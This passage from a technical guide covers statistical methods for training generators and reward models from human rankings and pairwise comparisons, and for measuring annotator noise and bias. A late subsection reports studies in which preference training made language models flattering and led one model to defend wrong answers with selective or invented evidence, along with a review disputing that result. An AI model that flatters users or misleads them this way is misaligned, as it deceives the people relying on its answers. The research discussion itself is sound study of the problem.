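A ranking of four equally good samples contains six pairs, but by Fisher information, the usual statistical measure, it is worth about 3.8 independent comparisons. A ranking of nine such samples contains 36 pairs and is worth about 12. A program that counts every pair as an independent comparison will therefore overstate the precision of its estimated scores.

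*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a related problem with OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team first shuffled the pairs from all its rankings into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response in a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could train the model on the same text eight times.

The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from one list in the same training step. The model then scored each response once and used that score in every pair, which also saved computing time. A step covered up to 2,304 pairs from 64 prompts. The team reports much better accuracy on held-out comparisons but gives no figures. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keeping the pairs together is still the usual practice.

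OpenAI also divided each list's loss by its number of pairs, so a list of nine samples counted the same as a list of four, rather than six times as much. This arguably gives the longer list too little weight, since it carries about 3.2 times as much information when the samples are equally good.

### One ranking, two likelihoods

In the earlier example, where images A to D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Plackett–Luce gives this order a probability of 0.313. Splitting the ranking gives six Bradley–Terry terms instead. Three pairs have a score gap of 1, two have a gap of 2, and one has a gap of 3:

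0.731³ × 0.881² × 0.953 = 0.289.

The two results are close, but the second is not the probability of a ranking, because independent comparisons can also produce cycles. Of the 64 possible outcomes of six comparisons, 24 form an order and 40 contain a cycle. With these scores, the outcomes with cycles have a total probability of 28%. Excluding them raises the probability of A > B > C > D from 29% to 40%, compared with 31% under Plackett–Luce.

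Splitting a full ranking into all its pairs does little harm. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that if annotators rank as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, fitting the pairs and fitting the full rankings both approach the true scores as the data grow. Fitting the full rankings eventually takes fewer rankings to reach the same accuracy. For equally good samples, the paper's formulas imply that splitting requires about 6.5% more lists of four, or 14% more lists of nine.

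The researchers also simulated rankings of four and nine samples, in datasets of 10 to 500 rankings. The full-ranking method had the smaller error as the data grew, and its advantage was larger with nine samples. The proofs and the simulation assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A real reward model also learns its features, so the size of the advantage could differ.

A shortage of comparisons for some kinds of sample can do much more damage. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with four options in which choosing the one with the highest estimated score does badly on average, however large the dataset, because an option with few comparisons can get a high score by chance. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score solves the problem. The penalty that keeps a generator close to its starting version has a similar effect.

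### Which pairs give biased scores

When a team keeps only some of the pairs, or annotators give only part of a ranking, the choice of pairs can distort the learned scores. Under Plackett–Luce, the safe rule is to pair a sample whose exact place in the list is known with every sample below it, and to weight those pairs equally. Khetan and Oh explain that other selections generally produce scores that stay wrong even with unlimited data.

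To see how wrong, suppose that every list contains one sample with a score of 1 and three with a score of 0, and that annotators rank exactly as Plackett–Luce assumes. Fitting Bradley–Terry to different selections of pairs would give these results:

| Pairs kept from each list of four | Estimated gap (true gap: 1) |
|---|---|
| All six pairs | 1.00 |
| The best against each of the others | 1.00 |
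| All five pairs implied by the best and the worst | 1.08 |
| The top two against the bottom two | 1.25 |
| The best against the worst only | 2.07 |
| Neighbours in the ranking only | 0.58 |

Keeping only the best and worst samples from each list exaggerates the gap between samples, because a weaker sample rarely comes first in a list where a better one comes last. Keeping only neighbouring samples understates it, because annotators are most likely to place two samples next to each other when they seem similar.

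Best-against-worst pairs are common in practice, and the Qwen-Image team used them for DPO. In this example, these pairs still put the samples in the right order, so they mainly affect the strength of training. Doubling the score gaps is equivalent to halving β in DPO, which lets the generator move further from its starting version. A team can partly compensate by raising β.

For the best-and-worst question recommended in the previous section, using all five pairs is a reasonable shortcut. The exact method is also easy with four samples, because the program only has to add the Plackett–Luce probabilities of the two rankings that fit the answer. With ten samples, 40,320 rankings would fit the answer. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* offers a faster calculation for answers like this, which order the groups but not the samples within each group.

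Khetan and Oh also found weights that make splitting more accurate. Each pair gets a weight of one divided by the number of samples below its winner. In A > B > C > D, A's three comparisons count a third each, B's two count half each, and C's single comparison counts fully. In a simulation where annotators ranked the top few of 128 samples, these weights matched the accuracy of the full Plackett–Luce method, while equal weights did worse. For four equally good samples, they would reduce the extra data needed from 6.5% to about 3%.

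Another of their simulations tested pairs picked at random from partial rankings. As the data grew, the safe rule's error kept shrinking, but estimates from the random pairs remained biased. With few rankings, however, the random pairs could give more accurate estimates because those estimates varied less. A small project may therefore lose little by using a slightly biased selection of pairs.

The rule depends on the model of how people rank. Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, developed a fast way to estimate Plackett–Luce scores from pairs. In Khetan and Oh's tests, it ran about four times as fast as their own method but was less accurate. Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, extended the analysis to other models, including one with normally distributed errors, and gave a condition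 under which only using all the pairs leads to the true scores. A team with full rankings and no strong reason to trust Plackett–Luce should therefore keep every pair.

### Accepted and rejected sets

Annotators who only mark images as usable or unusable divide the list into two sets. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, extend DPO to this kind of answer. Their loss is

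−log( sum of exp(r) over the accepted samples / sum of exp(r) over all samples ),

where r is β·log(π/π_ref), the score that DPO gives each sample. With one sample in each set, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

The loss can be low even when an accepted sample scores below a rejected one. Suppose annotators accept A and B and reject C and D, and the four have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After the scores are exponentiated, the accepted samples' share of the total is 88%. If A's score rises to 5 and B's falls to −1, the share rises to 98%, although B now scores below both rejected samples. The loss would still push B's score up, but only weakly. A team that needs every accepted sample to do well should check each sample's score.

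Gupta and colleagues report that their method improved win rate by up to about 17.5% over the best competing method on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test judged by a language model. In their main setup, a reward model supplied the sets, accepting the responses that scored above the average for their prompt. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works with people's own judgements.

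### Training a generator against a ranker

The generative adversarial ranking network of Yao and colleagues takes whole rankings without splitting them. The following steps use the settings from their experiments, with a list of four handwritten digits and a preference for smaller numbers:

1. The program takes a ranked list of real images, such as 1 > 2 > 3 > 9, and the generator produces a new image.
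2. The ranker gives each of the five images a score.
3. The program sets target scores that put the generated image last: 25, 20, 15 and 10 for the real digits and 0 for the generated one. It turns the targets and the ranker's scores into percentages, using the same formula as a single Plackett–Luce choice, and adjusts the ranker to bring the two sets of percentages closer together.
4. The program then sets new targets that put the generated image first, with 20 for that image and 15, 10, 5 and 0 for the real ones. This time it adjusts the generator, so that the ranker will score its images higher.
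5. The program repeats these steps with new lists and new images, for 100,000 rounds in the digit test.

Ranking generated images last trains the ranker to detect signs that an image is artificial. The generator can then score well only by producing realistic images of the preferred kind. When Yao and colleagues trained a ranker on real images alone and used it to guide a generator, the output was meaningless.

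Spacing the target scores further apart produces more zeros. When every list contains all ten digits, the theory predicts about 40% zeros at a spacing of 0.5 and 63% at 1, compared with the earlier figures of 15% at 0.1 and 99% at 5. The proof also requires the real images' targets to be far above the generated image's, so the lowest real digit gets a target of 10 and the generated image gets 0.

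These predictions no longer hold when lists leave out some digits, because the top-ranked digit then varies between lists. Higher-ranked digits still become more common. With a large spacing, the generator produced both zeros and ones when lists had two to ten digits, but only zeros when they had seven to ten.

Yao and colleagues compared their method with several others on these longer lists. A lower mean digit is better:

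| Method | Mean digit |
|---|---|
| Real images, for reference | 4.45 |
| Ordinary network trained on all images | 4.49 |
| Ordinary network with a separate ranker added | 4.63 |
| Ordinary network trained on each list's winner | 0.75 |
| Ordinary network trained on the top images in a learned ranking | 0.15 |
| Network that adds its own best images to the training data | 0.00 |
| Ranking network of Yao and colleagues | 0.00 |

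Training on list winners did worse than selecting images by a learned ranking because the best image in a list may not be good overall. If a list contains only the digits 3 to 9, its winner is a 3, and 30% of lists of seven different digits chosen at random contain no zero. A learned ranking combines information from many lists, so it can place this 3 below the zeros that won other lists. The same problem arises when an annotator picks the best of four bad images.

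The biased selection probably doesn't explain the whole score of 0.75. If the lists were random sets of different digits, even the winners from lists of seven digits would average only 0.375. The rest of the error may come from the generator or from the program that read its digits.

The results for photographs are less clear. Here the preferences were pairs, and the learned ranking selected the top half of the images. The scores measure how strongly the images show each attribute:

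| Attribute | Real images | Trained on pair winners | Trained on top half of learned ranking | Ranking network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 0.59 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 2.29 |
| Comfortable shoes | −5.06 | −2.66 | −0.91 | −0.90 |
| Open shoes | −0.36 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 3.75 |
| Sporty shoes | 4.09 | 5.28 | 4.48 | 7.07 |

Training on pair winners beat the learned ranking for smiles and sporty shoes, so a learned ranking isn't always enough. Keeping half of a collection is a generous selection, and a stricter cut might have done better, although it would have left fewer training images. The ranking network scored highest on every attribute, though only narrowly on comfort. Its images also came closest to the high-ranked real images on a standard measure of visual quality.

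People made few of the comparisons in these tests. The digit preferences came from labels, and most of the smile preferences came from a trained ranker. Similar rankers, trained on more than 4,000 human comparisons for each attribute, supplied the shoe preferences. Rankers trained on the same human comparisons also scored the results, so any mistake the rankers learned could have affected both the training and the test. The images in the table were only 32 pixels wide, far smaller than those from current generators.

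The method can also learn from two groups of users at once by scoring each group's attribute separately. When Yao and colleagues combined preferences for open shoes and for comfortable shoes, the generator produced a compromise that avoided the shoes ranked lowest on either attribute. For directly opposed preferences, such as open and not open, they recommend separate generators or one that takes the wanted attribute as an input.

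### Comparisons between groups of samples

In the digit test, the network that added its own images to the training data also reached a mean digit of 0.00, but its zeros were all identical. Ranking single images would not reveal this fault, because each image was fine alone and the repetition was visible only in a group.

The method in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* trains on preferences between groups of samples. It averages log(π/π_ref) over each group, then applies the DPO loss to the two averages instead of to the scores of two single samples. With groups of five, each comparison involves ten samples, so training takes more memory and computation.

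The researchers tested this on a language model that was supposed to pick random whole numbers but strongly favoured 7. They built about 3,000 pairs of groups of numbers, with the evenly spread group in each pair preferred to the uneven one. On 100 test prompts, the model trained on groups gave a more even spread than one trained with ordinary DPO 80% of the time. With IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser, the group version gave the more even spread 95% of the time.

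The image experiment used 40 occupations for training and 10 for testing. Each preferred group had six images covering both genders and three races, while the rejected images came from the original generator. The table gives the chance that two images drawn at random from the results differ in gender, and the chance that they differ in race. An even mix would score 0.50 for gender and 0.67 for race.

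| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Ordinary training on the preferred images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO on single images | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| DPO on groups of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

Group comparisons gave the best result, but ordinary training on the preferred images produced most of the improvement. A team that can assemble a balanced set of examples may not need comparisons.

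For fiction, the preferred stories came from a model with instructions to write in five genres, and the rejected ones came from an older model without those instructions. GPT-4o scored the quality of the trained model's stories out of 14 and identified their genres. The last column measures how far the mix of genres was from even, so lower is better:

| Training | Quality | Distance from an even mix |
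|---|---|---|
| DPO, single stories | 10.57 | 0.170 |
| DPO, groups of three | 10.67 | 0.126 |
| DPO, groups of five | 11.48 | 0.142 |
| IPO, single stories | 10.62 | 0.125 |
| IPO, groups of three | 11.19 | 0.094 |
| IPO, groups of five | 10.81 | 0.050 |

Every group version beat its single-story version on both measures, but larger groups were not always better. On ordinary instructions, training on groups helped only when the preference labels were noisy. When GPT-4o judged which group was better, training on groups had no advantage over training on single responses.

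Programs or language models supplied all these preferences, so the experiments don't show how consistently people can judge variety. The averaging also limits what the method can learn. Suppose people prefer a set with one man and one woman to a set of two men or two women. The mixed set's score is the average of the man's score and the woman's score, so it can't be higher than both. If all-male and all-female sets were rejected equally often, the best fit would give men and women equal scores and leave the generator's original balance unchanged. The method could still correct the image generator because the rejected images mostly shared that generator's bias.

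A reward model that scores the whole set at once would not have this limit, but it would need comparisons between sets as training data. An annotator comparing two sets of four images has to look at eight images to give one answer. For a property that a program can count, such as the share of women among generated engineers, measuring the balance directly takes less work. Asking people to compare sets makes more sense for variety that is hard to count, such as whether four illustrations offer a client different ideas.

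## Finding out how noisy the comparisons are

All the training methods in the previous section take the annotators' answers as given, including accidental clicks and choices that people would reverse a week later. Researchers call such answers noise. The word covers five problems, and collecting more comparisons solves only some of them.

| Problem | Example | Effect of more answers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
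| Slips | Someone clicks the wrong image | They average out | Easy pairs with known answers |
| Near-ties | Two images are about equally good | The votes settle near 50–50, which is correct | Repeated pairs, tie or strength buttons |
| Inconsistency | Someone prefers bright colours on Monday and muted ones on Thursday | It averages out if people waver in both directions | Repeated pairs, counts of cycles |
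| Real disagreement | Half of the annotators like short answers and half like long ones | The split becomes clearer but doesn't go away | Several annotators on the same pairs |
| Shared bias | Nearly everyone picks the confident answer, even when it is wrong | The wrong answer looks more certain | Reversed order, hard pairs with known answers |

### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared 75 pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then compared them again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". This difference is consistent with near-ties causing much of the inconsistency, but with so few pairs it could be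 chance. People could also answer "about the same", and choosing that the second time presumably counted as a change, so outright reversals may have been rarer than 32%.

Repeats are most useful alongside a measure of how often different people agree. The Novartis chemists' kappas imply that a chemist gave the same answer twice on about 80% of pairs, while two chemists agreed on only 66% to 70%. If individual inconsistency were the only source of disagreement, two chemists would agree as often as one chemist agrees with himself. The gap of 10 to 14 points therefore probably comes from differences between chemists. Some of it could also come from memory, since people who remember their first answer tend to repeat it. Repeated pairs should therefore come days apart, mixed in with new ones.

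### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that two annotators each find it with probability p, making their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, each is right about (1 + √0.46) / 2 = 84% of the time, so the flip rate is about 16%. This estimate needs a few hundred pairs labeled by both annotators. With 400 pairs, the 95% interval for each annotator's accuracy runs from about 81% to 87%, and with 75 pairs, from about 75% to 91%.

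In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. By the formula, each expert was right 83% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 92% of the time. The researchers are wrong to call 71.4% a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. A model that always found the right answer would match a single expert on 83% of pairs. Even if there are no right answers, a model that always predicts the more popular choice matches a random expert at least as often as a second expert does.

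The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If all annotators instead get the same 46% of pairs right and guess on the other 54%, two annotators still agree 73% of the time, but each is right only 73% of the time. So if errors are independent, 84% is the highest accuracy consistent with 73% agreement.

A bias that annotators share can raise their agreement while lowering their accuracy. Suppose that on 20% of pairs, the worse answer is longer and everyone picks it. On the remaining pairs, each annotator is independently right 78.5% of the time. Agreement is again 73%, but accuracy is only 63%. Taking the majority vote of a hundred people on each pair would raise accuracy to nearly 80%. Adding more people could not raise it above 80%, because the majority would still be wrong on every pair where length misled people.

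### Taste or near-ties?

In the app-screen study by Peng and colleagues, any two of the 20 participants agreed on an average of 62.4% of pairs, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 75%. If every participant had been 75% accurate on every pair, only about 25 of the 600 pairs would have split 10–10 or 11–9, but 106 did.

The participants' reasons suggest that taste played a large part in those even splits, though near-ties could also explain them. Thirteen participants went back to the 106 pairs, explained their choices and were free to change them. They kept 92.7% of their choices, but this is a weak test of consistency because they could see what they had chosen before. The reasons each person gave on two halves of the prompts are better evidence. People who stressed readability over visual polish in one half usually did so in the other, with a median correlation of 0.92. The correlation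 was 0.84 for preferring simple screens to complete ones, but only 0.53 for light or dark colours. These figures come from groups of only 7 to 13 people.

Near-ties seem to matter more in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where people compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person chose a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had removed one of the six annotators for agreeing less with the others, so the results overstate how much the original six agreed.

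### Counting cycles

Preference cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, can reveal inconsistency without repeated pairs or known answers. This works only if people judge the pairs separately instead of ranking a list.

If one person compares all the pairs among n samples, the number of cycles follows from how many times each sample won. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) gives the formula as

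c = n(n² − 1)/24 − ½ × the sum of (wins − (n − 1)/2)².

Suppose six images win 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 comparisons. The squared differences from the mean of 2.5 wins add up to 15.5, so the number of three-way cycles is c = 8.75 − 15.5/2 = 1. That cycle is among the three images with three wins each. The maximum number of cycles for an even number of samples is (n³ − 4n)/24, which is 8 here. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, from 1940, is one minus the ratio of the actual number of cycles to the maximum, or 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

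A coefficient above zero can come from guessing. Random answers make a cycle in a quarter of triples on average, which gives an expected coefficient of 0.375 for six samples and 0.5 for four. Each person's count of cycles should therefore be compared with the number expected from guessing.

Counting cycles separately for each person is important because pooled votes can form a cycle even when everyone is consistent. For example, if three people rank three samples as ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how often this happens. Individual counts also show who is having trouble. In *Wavelet-Based Fast Decoding of 360-Degree Videos* (2022), some participants produced all the cycles and the rest produced none. Cycles can result from incompetence, lapses of attention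 or samples that are too alike, according to *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024).

Cycle counts also help to interpret agreement. If each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, a triple forms a cycle with probability q(1 − q), which is half the rate at which two such annotators disagree. If they agree 73% of the time, each should make cycles in 13.5% of triples. A much lower rate suggests that people have different but consistent tastes, though it could also mean that their errors mostly swap samples next to each other in quality, which rarely creates a cycle. Showing people the same pairs again can separate the two explanations, because people with settled tastes will give the same answers.

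Model judges make cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. A low rate doesn't rule out bias, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never makes a cycle.

### Position, length and known answers

Showing a pair in both orders separates a preference for a sample from a preference for its position on the screen. Someone who picks the same sample both times is responding to the content, while someone who picks the same side both times may be responding to position. A person guessing at random will also pick the same side twice half of the time, but will pick left twice as often as right twice, so a difference between those two counts indicates position bias.

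The clearest measurements of position bias come from model judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), model judges picked whichever response came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second on 4.2%. They kept their verdict after the swap in only 64.8% of cases. The bias varies greatly between models and tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models chose the first text 11% of the time in some runs and 92% in others.

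If a project already randomises the order in which people see the two samples, it can test for position bias without collecting extra comparisons by counting how often the first sample wins. If position has no effect, the first sample should win between 47% and 53% of 1,000 comparisons about 95% of the time.

Length is harder to test, because longer answers often contain more useful information. In the same set of *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, people chose the longer response 60.2% of the time and model judges chose it 64.9% of the time. The researchers note that length and content varied together, so neither figure measures bias on its own. The difference between people and models is more informative. For overall quality, it was close to zero when the two responses were similar in length, but 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. A direct test would pair an answer with a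 padded copy that adds no information, since people who often choose the copy are rewarding length itself.

Such a pair has a known answer, which makes it one of the few tests that can detect a bias every annotator shares. A project also needs easy pairs, such as an image of the requested harbour against an image of a bicycle, to identify annotators who aren't looking. Easy pairs won't show whether careful annotators are fooled by a polished mistake.

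High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that all the annotators share. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split their comparisons into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements had labels and 0.966 when they didn't, so the study had enough data to average out most random errors. But a shared bias would affect both halves equally, so it wouldn't lower the reliability.

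### What published noise estimates measure

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in several public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |

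People supplied the judgements in all three datasets, but the labels mean different things, so the results don't show that HH-RLHF's annotators made eleven times as many mistakes as HelpSteer's. Pan and colleagues' method assesses one response at a time. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so each response apparently appears alone with the label "chosen" or "rejected". Those labels depend on the other response in the pair. A poor answer that beat a terrible one is correctly labelled "chosen", but a classifier given only the poor answer will predict "rejected".

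Perfect annotators could therefore produce many flags. Suppose each response is compared with randomly chosen others and the better one always wins. A response better than 60% of the others will win 60% of its comparisons, so the best guess of the label from that response alone will be wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all responses, the best guess conflicts with 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct.

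Pan and colleagues labeled HelpSteer's responses high or low by splitting their helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4, at the median. A rating describes a single response, so a classifier can predict it more easily. Cleanlab also misses any bias that the classifier learns. If annotators always gave long answers high ratings, the classifier would learn to predict those ratings, and Cleanlab wouldn't flag them.

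In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses, for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar prompts, but over the whole dataset only 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) conflicted. Both figures can be true if a few consistent people account for many of the pairs. The overall figure better measures how much of the data is affected.

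One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, probably because there was little in it to judge. But a change in a rating doesn't necessarily reverse a comparison. If one response falls from 80 to 60 while the other stays at 40, the first still ranks higher. The PRISM figures therefore can't be converted into a flip rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency may not average out. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the others. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Strict raters may therefore look more reliable than they are.

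The highest rates of disagreement come from a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices between stretches of movement with the task's own reward. The choices contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, which the paper attributes to exceptionally noisy annotation. But random choices would contradict it only about 50% of the time, so if the excess isn't chance, people were probably judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked.

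The training results also suggest that these labels have some value. Yang and colleagues' method learned from them and scored 70 and 89 on the two tasks, and the second score was the best of the three methods tested. But the method also learned from the recorded movements, so the labels may not have contributed much. Still, a team should ask a few annotators what they were looking for before calling such choices errors.

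### When disagreement is information

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that most disagreement between annotators comes from differing preferences, not mistakes. They studied two sets of human judgements on chatbot responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs were divided in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divided pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

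| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Preferences about answer length are a matter of personal taste and may also reflect a shared bias. Most people may lean towards longer answers while many others consistently prefer short ones.

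The causes of disagreement are the researchers' interpretations, and a difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's choice. The study didn't repeat pairs, so there is also no way to tell how many annotators would have given the same answer again. Reward models trained in the standard way favoured one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed, and this finding doesn't depend on those interpretations. A generator trained on such a reward model will learn one side's preference as if everyone shared it.

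*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) takes the argument further by dropping the assumption that a prompt has one best response. Twenty people in Malaysia marked responses to 107 prompts about local issues as acceptable or not, with three responses per prompt and three people judging each response. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support. Choosing only the most accepted response would discard the others, even if they were reasonable. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

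The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct points of view than it looks. People were generous and accepted 65% of all the responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, since in some of them people defend a discarded response on coherent practical or cultural grounds. The result doesn't make comparisons invalid, because people can find two responses acceptable and still prefer one.

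### Flattering and persuasive answers

Raters can share a bias toward answers that please or convince them without being right. Sharma and colleagues labelled the features of responses in HH-RLHF and estimated which features made people choose them. They found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs (described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). More recent work suggests that the tendency is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined human choices in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and used a program to grade how much each response validated the user. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user was right.

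Even a slight preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives agreeable answers a score advantage of 0.2. With β set to 0.1, the generator that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If half of the original model's answers were agreeable, 88% of the trained model's would be.

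It is less clear whether this happens in practice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at each stage of training and found that they had acquired most of their flattery before the preference stage, which often added little or none. The four most flattering datasets all came from the earlier stage, in which models imitate example answers.

Looking for flattery in the preferred answers may also miss its source. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model learned to give in to users through DPO, although the chosen and rejected responses in its training data were about equally agreeable and the researchers found no obvious examples of giving in. A team should therefore check what annotators reward and also test the trained model directly, for example by having users object to correct answers.

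People may also reward answers that are persuasive but wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. One reward model for the questions had learned from human comparisons on Chatbot Arena. People had three minutes to judge each answer, without knowing whether it came from the original or the trained model. Their approval rate was 9.4 percentage points higher for the model trained with that reward model, although correctness barely improved. When both models were wrong, people accepted 46.7% of the original model's answers and 70.2% of the trained model's.

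The trained model often defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, the share of incorrect programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points after training, but the reward in that task came from passing the two simplest tests, not from human choices.

A later review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on these results. The reviewers tried to repeat only the Chatbot Arena experiment and failed to replicate its result. The original code had cut off some of the models' inputs, which made it hard for the models to learn to answer correctly. According to a fuller account of the review, fixing the bugs reversed the result, and training then appeared to make the answers much more accurate. The reviewers still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive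 to mislead people.

The original study is better evidence of how poorly people judge under time pressure. Even before the disputed training, participants misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers about the passages, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They earned more for correct judgements, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Three minutes was probably too short to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

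## Reducing the noise and training with what remains

An agreement rate of 73% implies a flip rate of 16%, which more than doubles the number of comparisons a project needs. Suppose people prefer image A to image B by 70:30. If random errors reverse a share e of the answers, A's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. At 16%, the 20-point lead becomes 13.6 points, so the recorded split is about 64:36. The number of answers needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the project needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many.

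| Flip rate | Signal left | Answers needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 16% | 68% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. Their proof assumes a simple model and purely random flips at a known rate. For estimating score gaps, the factor is exact only when the samples are evenly matched. If people would split 90:10 without flips, a 16% flip rate multiplies the number of answers needed by 4.2. This is because the gap is estimated mainly from how often the weaker sample wins, and flips add false wins.

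By these figures, cutting the flip rate from 16% to 10% would let a project collect 28% fewer answers, so it would be worthwhile even if each answer took up to 38% longer.

### Asking again or asking about a new pair

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to have several people judge each pair and keep the majority answer. If three people are each right 84% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 93% of the time, but each pair costs three times as much to label.

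For training, money is usually better spent on new pairs than on repeat judgments. By the formula above, 3,000 pairs judged once are worth about 1,390 error-free comparisons, while 1,000 pairs judged three times are worth about 740. New pairs also show the model more kinds of sample. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) similarly found that, for image classification, labelling many images once beats labelling fewer images several times when unlabelled images cost almost nothing and workers are good enough. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) found that using one worker per comparison also took the least labelling to identify the better of two models, whether the improvement was large or small.

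Repeating judgements on the same pair becomes worthwhile when new pairs are expensive. At 84% accuracy, collecting three judgements per pair is a better use of money only if creating a new pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as one answer. A new pair of generated images costs far less than that, but a pair of molecules that a laboratory has to make may cost far more. Repeated judgements are also necessary to measure agreement and to build a test set with reliable answers.

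Asking two people, and a third only if they disagree, gives the same majority with an average of 2.27 answers per pair instead of three. This lowers the break-even cost of a new pair to about 1.1 answers.

It also helps to keep the individual votes, because a majority label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous. In the example, a unanimous vote of three is right 99% of the time, but a 2:1 vote is right only 84% of the time, the same as a single person's vote, because two of the votes cancel out.

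Each further vote helps less than the one before. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how much extra votes on the emotion in a line of dialogue helped predict another annotator's label. In three datasets, the second extra vote helped 32% to 38% as much as the first. No number of votes will settle a near-tie. Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which 22 annotators split 11–11 between two summaries.

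### Screening, training and pay

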